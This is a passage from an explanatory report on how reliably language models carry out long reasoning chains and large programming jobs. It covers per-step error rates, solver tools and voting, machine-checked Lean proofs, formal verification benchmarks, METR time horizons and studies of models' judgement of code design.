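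Earlier mistakes clearly hurt models that answer without reasoning first. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from them in the running sum, but a reasoning model can still do worse in a longer conversation. Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 either one question per set of equalities or up to ten in a row, and it made more errors when it had to answer several. They didn't alter its earlier answers, so the extra errors could come from past mistakes or from the added text. Even with only one question, it made errors more than 10% of the time in the hardest cases with 200 variables.

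Branching explains why some short problems are hard, such as the 11-move River Crossing, but it can't explain ProLong, which leaves the solver no choices. The most likely cause there is the number of statements. A proof at depth 20 establishes about 4,255 of them, compared with GPT-5's 2,176 additions in the running sum. If GPT-5.5 answered "unprovable" whenever it lost track of the proof, its 67% score would mean that it completed about a third of the valid proofs. GPT-5 would complete 4,255 steps about 65% of the time at its running-sum error rate. This is a rough comparison between two different models, but the two completion rates are of the same order, and a ProLong step is harder because the model has to search tens of thousands of tokens and keep the objects in the right order.

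Accuracy does fall with length, but the newest models in these tests stay accurate over hundreds or thousands of simple steps as long as they can write them down. They don't always write them down, though. Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote only slightly more for a proof of 5,000 statements than for one of 200, and the Apple team saw models write less as puzzles got harder. A programmer therefore can't count on a model to notice that a job needs more written reasoning than usual.

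The direction of the errors matters for software too. Before changing when the online shop takes a lamp off its stock count, a programmer needs to know which other code depends on the count. A model that loses track of a link in a set of equalities tends to answer that there is no link. If it made the same kind of mistake in the shop's code, it would report that no other code depends on the count, and `cancel_order` would wrongly be left unchanged.

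## Do tools and automatic checking remove the limit on long chains?

The models that failed on ProLong had to work without a Prolog interpreter. A coding agent has no such restriction, so it can run a search, write a short program to do a calculation, or submit its work to a checker and try again if the checker rejects it. Each of these reduces the number of steps the model has to get right unaided.

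### Handing the exact steps to a solver

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared twelve models with and without a tool in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main task is to put a shuffled row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, turning 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 2 3 4 5 takes three swaps: 3 with 1, then 4 with 2, then 3 with 2. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that solve it, and depths ranged from 1 to 60. The task needs little planning, because any swap that puts two neighbours into the right relative order brings the solution closer, so it mostly tests whether a model can keep track of the row.

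The models first worked in writing only, then with a solver, a program that finds the shortest list of swaps. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Depth of puzzle | Right without the solver | Right with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

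On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models got 17–42% right alone and 76–94% right with the solver. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of them, went from 35% to 94%. Guo and colleagues define a model's "Deterministic Horizon" as the depth at which its unaided accuracy falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 swaps for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Encouraging the models to reason longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

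The solver returns the full list of swaps, so the model only has to pass on the puzzle and copy the reply. Most of the remaining failures were formatting and copying errors. GPT-4o's decline from 94% to 82% is about what we would expect if each extra swap to copy carried a 0.3% risk of error. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is the most a tool could contribute, because few real tools return a perfect answer.

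Some programming jobs come close to this. A program that analyses the online shop's code can list most of the functions that depend on the stock count, without the model tracing any links itself.

### An error rate that grows

The horizon-length formula gives every step the same risk. Guo and colleagues let the risk rise with the position d of the step in the chain:

error at step d = ε₀ + g × d

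For GPT-4o they estimate that ε₀ is 0.02 and g is 0.001. The model then gets about 2% of the early swaps wrong, and 5% of the swaps around the thirtieth. Adding up these risks gives an upper limit on the chance of a flawless chain of d steps:

P(no error) ≤ exp(−ε₀d − gd²/2)

At 30 steps, the formula gives exp(−0.60 − 0.45), or 35%, and GPT-4o solved 34% of the puzzles at that depth. The predicted chance of success falls to one half at about 22 steps, whereas with a constant 2% risk per step it would fall that far at about 35. It stays at 95% or above only up to 2.4 steps.

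The researchers fitted both numbers to GPT-4o's results, so the close match at 30 steps isn't an independent test. Still, a constant risk per step fitted those results clearly worse, which agrees with Zhao's finding that the same arithmetic steps go wrong more often in a longer task. Deeper puzzles also used longer rows, so part of the growth in risk could come from having more items to track. But Guo and colleagues found similar horizons on other tasks in which only the length varied.

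The researchers explain the growth in errors by attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier token. As the reasoning gets longer, the model spreads its attention over more text and focuses less sharply on the current state of the row. The researchers measured this spreading in five open models and found that it increased with each step, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the tokens that record the row, though they didn't measure this.

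Guo and colleagues also argue that the architecture limits the horizon, so training can't extend it much. Their main evidence is an experiment on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on 5,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose only from 18.4% to 19.3%. The failure of one training method on one small model is weak evidence that every method would fail. Huang and colleagues' gradual training, for instance, took an even smaller model much further than ordinary training did.

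They also found that the horizon grew with a model's internal width, from about 20 swaps to 28. That trend comes from four open models of roughly two sizes, and the researchers say a formula using the total number of parameters fits just as well. o3-mini had the longest horizon despite being smaller than o3, which suggests that how a model reasons also matters.

The experiment shows that models up to late 2025 lost track of a changing row after 20 to 30 swaps. These figures are probably too low for the reasoning models, because they ran at medium effort. They also don't apply to every kind of step, since GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in the running-sum test.

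### Small steps and votes

If errors become more likely as the model's own text grows, one remedy is to start each step with a fresh prompt. Meyerson and colleagues did this for every move in the Towers of Hanoi, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. In Guo's formula, this removes g × d and leaves only ε₀.

Voting then reduces ε₀ by an amount that depends on how many votes ahead a move must be to win. The table shows the results of the voting formula for the 20-disk puzzle at three levels of accuracy, assuming that all the wrong answers agree.

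| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of a wrong move, with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 730 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 970,000 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 997 million | 3 | 3.0 |

If its errors are independent, a model that gets one move in ten wrong could therefore finish the puzzle at about three times the cost of a model that gets one in a thousand wrong.

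The steps have to be small, however. If the model gets 99% of moves right, the whole job costs about 10% more with ten moves per call than with one, by the paper's cost formula. It costs 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000. Almost every 1,000-move answer contains a mistake, so the system has to collect a huge number of answers before enough correct ones agree.

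The researchers already knew how to divide the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into steps. In a preliminary experiment, they instead had agents propose ways to split a problem in two and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which also has well-known steps. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one, whereas with a reliable checker it only has to turn up once. If a model writes a valid proof of some small result one time in ten, voting is of little use, but 44 attempts give a 99% chance that the checker will accept one of them.

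### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written for Lean, a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

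This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that language models can't sustain long chains of logic, and it depended on the checker. Suppose a model made one mistake in every 100,000 lines. Then 17 million lines would contain 170 mistakes on average, and the chance of no mistakes would be e⁻¹⁷⁰, or about one in 10⁷⁴. Even the 76,000-line version would be slightly more likely than not to contain a mistake. To have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without one, the model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. Lean rejects a faulty step as soon as it checks it, so the author can repair the step before anything else depends on it.

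People then had to check that the program had proved the right thing. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the files compile, the theorem they prove is that statement, and the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

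A proof of 17 million lines is a network of smaller results rather than a single chain of 17 million steps, and the much shorter rewrite suggests that a large part of the original was avoidable. In a similar project in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved decades earlier. Dozens of agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical account, the work was divided into single theorems, and an agent posted each theorem and its proof to a shared network once the checker had accepted the proof. There were 29,511 theorems, averaging about 440 lines each.

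This is the Hanoi method, except that a checker replaces the votes and agents do much of the work of dividing the problem. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that the achievement shows what formalisation can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics. For Fermat, the agents mostly carried out a known plan. Nobody had a plan for proving the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is also evidence about finding a plan, although a mathematician and a model found this one together.

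The checker establishes that a proof is correct but doesn't make it understandable. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, although the Lean community had already certified the proof by then.

### What a proof about a program needs

Tests check only the inputs that somebody chose, while formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The shop's specification might require that the stock count always equal the number of lamps on the shelf minus the number in paid orders that haven't shipped. After the change that deducts lamps at payment, `cancel_order` would break this rule for unpaid orders, so nobody could prove that the program meets its specification, even though the shop's only test still passes.

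Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much tests miss. They took the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real requests from Python projects, and gave each one a formal specification, a reference solution and a machine-checked proof. When they tested Claude Opus 4.8, about a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input.

Giving the agent the correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%. Asking it to write its own specification and verify its code against that brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit in which other models looked for faults. The faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

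In one of the problems, for example, the plotting library matplotlib was cutting off the tops of some histograms because it calculated the wrong frame for the plot. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second condition, a frame that was far too large would also meet the specification, and an agent could write a valid proof for a useless program.

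The guarantee has other gaps. The Lean kernel can't check Python, so the fix must be translated into Lean, and the proof covers only the translation. Proving every function that the new code calls would also take too long, so the researchers specified what the unchanged functions should do and assumed that they do it. They tested the translation and these assumptions on large numbers of generated inputs and had models look for counterexamples, but proved neither. And as Brooks warned, a proof can't show that the specification is right. The tasks were also small, with an average of two changed functions and 14 lines.

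*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that avoids the problem of translation by using 43 whole projects built in Lean, mostly based on real Python libraries. People reviewed all 2,705 specifications in advance. A simple one requires every newly created bank account to have a balance of zero, whatever else is in the ledger. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs, and a project counted as solved only if they proved every specification.

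The strongest agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. On the hardest ones it didn't prove any specifications, so the failures weren't just occasional slips that added up over a long job. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, whether or not the agents also had to write the code. The difficult specifications often described rules that held across several modules, such as the one tying the shop's stock count to its orders. Agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first proving intermediate results that many proofs could share. They also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

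Claude's agents began work on Fermat's Last Theorem in the same month and did build a large shared stock of results. The difference may depend less on what models can do than on how people organise the agents, how long the agents run and how much published mathematics they can follow. The two projects differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered.

Even the people writing Vero's specifications made mistakes, so the researchers let an agent submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method can't find errors in a specification that is wrong but still possible to satisfy.

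The specification is easiest to get when a trusted program already exists. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for a faster version of a program together with a proof that it behaves exactly like the old one. They succeeded both on single functions and in applications. The old program serves as the complete specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new version keeps any bugs in the old one.

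Somebody has to describe what a new feature should do. The Riemann hypothesis fits into one sentence, and specialists agree on what it means, though nobody has proved it. A full specification of the shop would have to settle many questions that the owner may not have considered.

Formal verification doesn't assess design either, because the shop with one table of permitted moves and the shop with five separate checks meet the same specifications. It might still discourage the copies a little, because an agent would have to prove the same rule in five places. It would also help when the collection counter opens and somebody adds the rule that customers can't cancel an order awaiting pickup. The proof for the phone app would then fail, and the programmer would learn of the mistake before any customer did, but would still have to find and update all five checks.

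## How large a piece of software can a model finish?

Few software teams write formal specifications, so researchers mostly use hidden tests to measure how much a model can build. These tests let them compare jobs of very different sizes.

### From single functions to bug fixes

The earliest tests of code-writing models used self-contained problems that a short function could solve. In 2023, SWE-bench used real problems from existing Python projects, and the best model solved under 2% of them. The model had to write each fix in one attempt, using files that a search program had picked out, and couldn't run any code. By 2026, the best agents solved more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for fairness. The cleaner subset and the agents' tools account for some of the rise, but a gain this large also required much better models.

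The jobs are small, though. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the human developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified. The average fix changes 38 lines in two or three files, and half of them change 25 lines or fewer. The surrounding project averages about 250,000 lines, all written before the agent starts. In the online shop, a similar job would be correcting `cancel_order` after somebody reports that the stock count goes up when customers cancel unpaid orders. The person who wrote the report has already noticed the fault, and earlier programmers have already decided how the shop fits together.

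### Timing the job with people

Lines of code are a poor measure of a job's size, because two programs that do the same thing can differ greatly in length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, used human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

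1. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An agent attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
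4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success and t the human time, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is higher for a more capable agent, and β determines how much the chance of success drops each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve with each doubling. An agent with a two-hour horizon then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task (odds of four to one), and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task (odds of one to four).

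A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are designed to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people it times don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR also doesn't treat a job as long if it only repeats something short, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

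### The estimates of November 2026

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

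A working week, about 40 hours, falls between the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year and the 100 hours she had come to expect by March.

At a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which years and tasks are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. The revision also raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mostly because METR had changed the set of tasks.

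### How much the hours can bear

The human times are the least reliable part of the measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and noted that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher among long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

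Much of this is due to cost. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but if most of their lengths are also estimates, the 40-hour figure depends heavily on guesses about how fast people work.

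*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such errors matter. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, which is expected if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. If the recorded times are off by as much as engineers typically differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

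The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor also lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor, so the ratio between two models doesn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler gives an example that the public data can't rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Their times would then be shorter than a typical engineer's, so recent models' horizons would be underestimated and the real growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

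A different problem, raised by Nguyen and Fithian, is that equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for a model than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement can therefore take a model from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold jump, is much harder.

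GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the fast growth just after it probably came from crossing the flat stretch. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, which makes more recent doublings easier to compare. However, the top of the scale is poorly tested for lack of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Proposals for large systems

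METR's tasks leave out work on large systems that many people have built over many years, which is what most professional programmers do. Peng and colleagues built LoLBench, released in September 2026, to test agents on such systems. The table compares it with earlier benchmarks, using their counts of the code that human developers wrote for each task. SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FeatureBench are successors to SWE-bench with longer tasks.

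| Benchmark | What the agent starts from | Average project size (lines) | Average lines changed | Average files changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Issue | 254,000 | 38 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Issue | 270,000 | 300 | 7.2 |
| DeepSWE | Issue | 67,000 | 1,670 | 11.6 |
| FeatureBench | Detailed specification | 491,000 | 2,050 | 15.4 |
| LoLBench | Proposal | 2,394,000 | 5,499 | 64.9 |

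LoLBench has 100 enhancement proposals from 29 open-source systems, including Python, Kubernetes and Apache Kafka. In an enhancement proposal, the people who run a project describe a planned change and its general design before anybody writes the code. One proposal was to replace the part of Python that reads a program's text and works out its structure. The proposals average about 5,000 words. An agent gets the proposal and the code as it stood before the change, and has up to six hours with no internet access. Each proposal is a separate job on code that other people wrote, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench have to keep extending their own code.

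Some of the hidden tests check the new behaviour and fail without the change. The others check for regressions and pass both before and after the developers' own change. All the tests of new behaviour go through the system's public interfaces, so an agent may organise its code differently from the developers. The proposal counts as resolved only if all the tests pass.

Peng and colleagues also report two scores for partial progress. One is the share of new-behaviour tests that pass. The other is the share of the proposal's sections that are complete, meaning that all their linked new-behaviour tests pass.

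Suppose the shop's owner writes a proposal for the collection counter with three sections: a state for orders awaiting pickup, a ban on cancelling them, and an e-mail that tells the customer to come. Of the ten hidden tests, four cover the new state, one covers the e-mail, and five try to cancel a waiting order, one from each of the five places in the code. An agent does everything except fix the phone app's check. It passes nine tests and completes two sections, but the proposal counts as unresolved, and customers can still use the phone app to get a refund and keep the lamp.

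The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and harness. The best two, both using Claude Opus 5, resolved 14% of the proposals. The average was 3.4% and the median 2%. Partial scores were also low. The best agent completed 26.3% of the sections and passed 52.7% of the new-behaviour tests, while the average agent completed 8% of the sections. The agents did some useful work that the strict scoring doesn't count, but most of the required work was still missing.

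Working longer didn't obviously help. Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness worked for about 58 minutes per proposal on average, far less than the time limit. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, it worked for about three hours and cost nearly three times as much, but resolved the same number of proposals.

The models date from the middle of 2026. Peng and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well do better. The projects are public, so the models' training data may have included parts of the finished code, which should have made the proposals easier if it had any effect.

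### What the agents missed

Peng and colleagues found that runs most often failed because the agent had found only some of the code it needed to change. Depending on the combination, agents edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human developers had edited. Most of the files they edited were the right ones, so their main mistake was leaving files out. Looking at more code helped only partly, because agents opened many irrelevant files and still missed relevant ones. The comparison with the developers' edits is imperfect, because a good solution needn't change exactly the same files.

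The researchers then gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its functions. The agents still had to write about the same amount of code.

| Agent | Resolved, proposal only | Resolved, with file list and function descriptions | Sections completed, proposal only | Sections completed, with the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% | 26.3% | 42.9% |
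| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% | 4.0% | 17.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash with this help beat Opus 5 without it. The additions point to the right places and show how the developers divided the work into functions, which is a large part of the design. Opus 5 still failed on two-thirds of the proposals with these decisions already made, so writing the code and keeping the rest of the system working are hard too.

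Missing information also causes failures on small jobs. For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 recent bug fixes and new features from Python and Java projects. The average fix has 57 lines, not much more than in SWE-bench Verified, yet 18 combinations of harness and model solved only 31.5% of the tasks on average. We can't compare this average directly with the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the size of the fixes isn't the main difficulty.

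Zhou and colleagues used the developers' discussions and final code to work out what each request left unsaid. A typical request left out four or five points that mattered. One request reported that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, removed spaces at the edges of the text when importing tab-separated files, even when the user had switched this off. The fix takes two lines, but the same code also imports comma-separated files, and the request didn't mention that their handling had to stay the same. Failing to work out such unstated requirements was the main problem in 24.5% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination.

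### A week-long horizon and a score of 14%

GPT-6 Astra can finish a week's work about half the time, while the best agents on LoLBench finish one proposal in seven. All-or-nothing scoring explains little of the difference, because METR also marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Some of the difficulty is length. LoLBench has no human completion times, but a change of 5,500 lines in 65 files of an unfamiliar system would take most newcomers far more than a week. If it takes twelve weeks, and the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, a model with a one-week horizon has odds of one to twelve, or about an 8% chance. That falls between the average LoLBench score and the best one. The twelve weeks are a guess, though, and nobody knows whether METR's curve holds for jobs that long.

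Length can't be the whole explanation, because giving Opus 5 the file list and function descriptions more than doubled its score without making the change any smaller. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything the agent needs, so they are more like LoLBench with these additions than without them. Length matters even less when a program can check the work as it goes. Agents have written millions of lines of proofs with Lean checking every step, and a million lines of software where an existing program showed what the result should do. A LoLBench agent can write its own tests, but it has to work out from the proposal what they should check, and it won't write a test for a link in the system it never found.

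Data from inside the AI companies suggest that this matters in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability, and METR didn't measure them, so an error in the estimate would change the ratios. But METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when researchers assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

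## Can models apply design principles, or only describe them?

Language models are trained on many textbook explanations of coupling and cohesion and can repeat them on request. Critics say the models don't apply these principles when they write code. Testing this requires code that works but is badly designed, because a model that checks only behaviour will find no problems in it.

### A fix that passes its tests and couples two classes

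Suppose the online shop sends refunds through a class, a bundle of data and the functions that work on it:

```python
class Refunds:
    def __init__(self, provider):
        self.provider = provider

    def refund(self, order):
        self.provider.pay_back(order)
```

Whoever creates a `Refunds` object hands it the payment provider to use, a practice called dependency injection. The nightly job that cancels unpaid orders creates one without a provider and crashes. A programmer asks an agent to fix the crash, and the agent removes the argument everywhere:

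```python
class Refunds:
    def __init__(self):
        self.provider = CardProvider()
```

The job runs and every test passes, because the shop only takes cards. But the refund code now depends on one provider. With the original class, a programmer could have added gift cards later by passing in a gift-card provider, without changing the class. The patched class would send gift-card refunds to the card company, which never received the money. The better fix was to change one line in the nightly job so that it passes the provider to the class.

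Saad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, used a program to make this kind of edit in code from 210 open-source Java projects. One version removed the argument, as above, another kept it but ignored it, and a third hid the choice of provider inside a helper function. The projects still compiled and passed their tests. The researchers removed the bodies of the other methods, so they knew exactly which pairs of classes were tightly coupled.

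For the cohesion task, the researchers started with classes whose methods all belonged together. They copied in methods from one to nine unrelated classes, along with the data those methods use, and gave each resulting class a random name. The model had to work out which methods belonged together.

### Less help and more noise

The researchers varied how much help the model got. With the most help, the prompt named pairs of classes and asked whether each pair was tightly coupled. With less, it named one class and asked for all the classes tightly coupled to it. With none, it contained only the code and asked for every tightly coupled pair. They also added distractors, classes with no connection to the altered ones or to each other, which made up between 10% and 90% of the code.

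They tested three DeepSeek-R1 models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are among the cheapest models in their families. The table shows the coupling results for three of the five models. The F1 score combines the share of reported pairs that are right with the share of real pairs that the model reported. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Pairs named, 10% distractors | One class named, 10% distractors | Code only, 10% distractors | Code only, 90% distractors |
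|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The first column is weak evidence that models recognise coupling. With few distractors, about 90% of the named pairs really are coupled, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.95. The noisiest prompts give better evidence, because always answering "yes" would score about 0.18 there, while GPT-5 Nano scored 0.79 and Gemini 0.77. Scores in the last column are also pulled down by the scarcity of real pairs, which makes a few false alarms lower the score more.

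Noise affected judgements of cohesion less than judgements of coupling. When the prompt named two methods and asked whether they belonged together, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 whether there were methods from one foreign class or nine. When it had to sort all the methods into groups without that guidance, its agreement with the right grouping fell from 0.44 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Saad and colleagues suggest that cohesion can be seen locally, in methods that use the same data, while finding coupling requires looking across all the classes.

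The DeepSeek models' written reasoning suggests that they missed pairs because they didn't check every class. Given only the code, with 90% distractors, the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned only about 61% of the classes in its reasoning. The models also wrote less when given only the code than when the prompt named a class. The models in the ProLong logic test also seem to have stopped before working through the whole problem. A complete search for the pairs would have been easy, since it only required reading each constructor once. A coding agent could write a short script to do it, but these models had no tools.

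Seven developers and researchers answered a sample of the same questions. The best models matched them on named pairs of classes. With no help and the most noise, the people scored 0.48 on coupling against 0.38 for the best model, and 0.70 on cohesion against 0.42. Each of these figures rests on at most seven questions, so the gaps are rough. The people had trouble with noise too, as their coupling score without help fell from 0.78 with little noise to 0.48 with the most.

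The study measures whether a model can spot a flaw, not whether it writes well-designed code, and Saad and colleagues say their results don't extend to redesigning software. It also tested only small or cheap models from 2025. The evidence supports a narrower criticism of these models than the usual one, which is that they could apply the definition of coupling to two classes that somebody pointed out, but often failed to find the classes themselves.

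### Earlier work on patterns and tidying up

Older studies summarised by Saad and colleagues found that help had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Gemini code from 180 real refactorings (changes that improve a program's structure without changing its behaviour). ChatGPT found 15.6% of the opportunities when asked in general terms what could be improved, and 86.7% when the prompt named the type of refactoring and narrowed down where to look. About 7% of its proposed solutions introduced bugs. Pudari and Ernst tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and found that its first suggestion missed the usual Python way of doing something in 92% of cases.

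Design patterns are named, reusable solutions to common design problems. Pandey and colleagues tested whether five models could distinguish five patterns in Java code. The models, such as CodeBERT, date from 2021 or earlier and couldn't follow instructions, so the researchers fed the models' internal values to a simple classifier. We can infer almost nothing about current models from the results. Kim later had ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Llama 3.1 apply five patterns to Java systems, and checked the results against a formal definition of each pattern. Checking code this way can establish that a pattern is present, but not that the system needed it. For example, a shop with one payment provider and no plans for another may be better off without dependency injection.

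### A benchmark with a score for taste

To test whether models use good design without being told to, researchers have to give them ordinary tasks and grade the code as well as its behaviour. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, notes that standard benchmarks such as SWE-bench don't measure quality. A few newer ones do, including FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench.

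*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) contains 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Snorkel AI, a data company, built it with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Snorkel does business with AI developers, so a benchmark that the best models mostly fail is also good publicity. But half of the tasks are public, and outsiders can rerun the grading.

Each task comes from a change that programmers made in February 2026 or later. Most of these programmers had already contributed to the project at least a hundred times. The request reads like a message to a colleague and leaves the design to the agent. One task adds support for jobs with several steps to Harbor, a program for running evaluations. The programmer who made the original change says every step needs its own health check, or a failed setup can go unnoticed. He hadn't thought of this until Harbor's maintainer raised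 it in review.

Test writers can't know in advance what an agent will name its files or functions, so for new features a second agent reads each submission and writes tests to fit it, following an expert's recipe. A submission that passes both these tests and the fixed ones counts as a basic solve. The tests can cover good practice that isn't specified in the request, such as using the project's existing login system instead of inventing another, so the basic score already includes some design judgement.

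A tasteful solve must also pass four more checks:

- It meets a rubric written for the task.
- Its code is less than twice as long as the original programmers' solution.
- It follows the project's own habits, such as its style and choice of libraries.
- It compares well enough with the original solution in approach, tidiness and craftsmanship.

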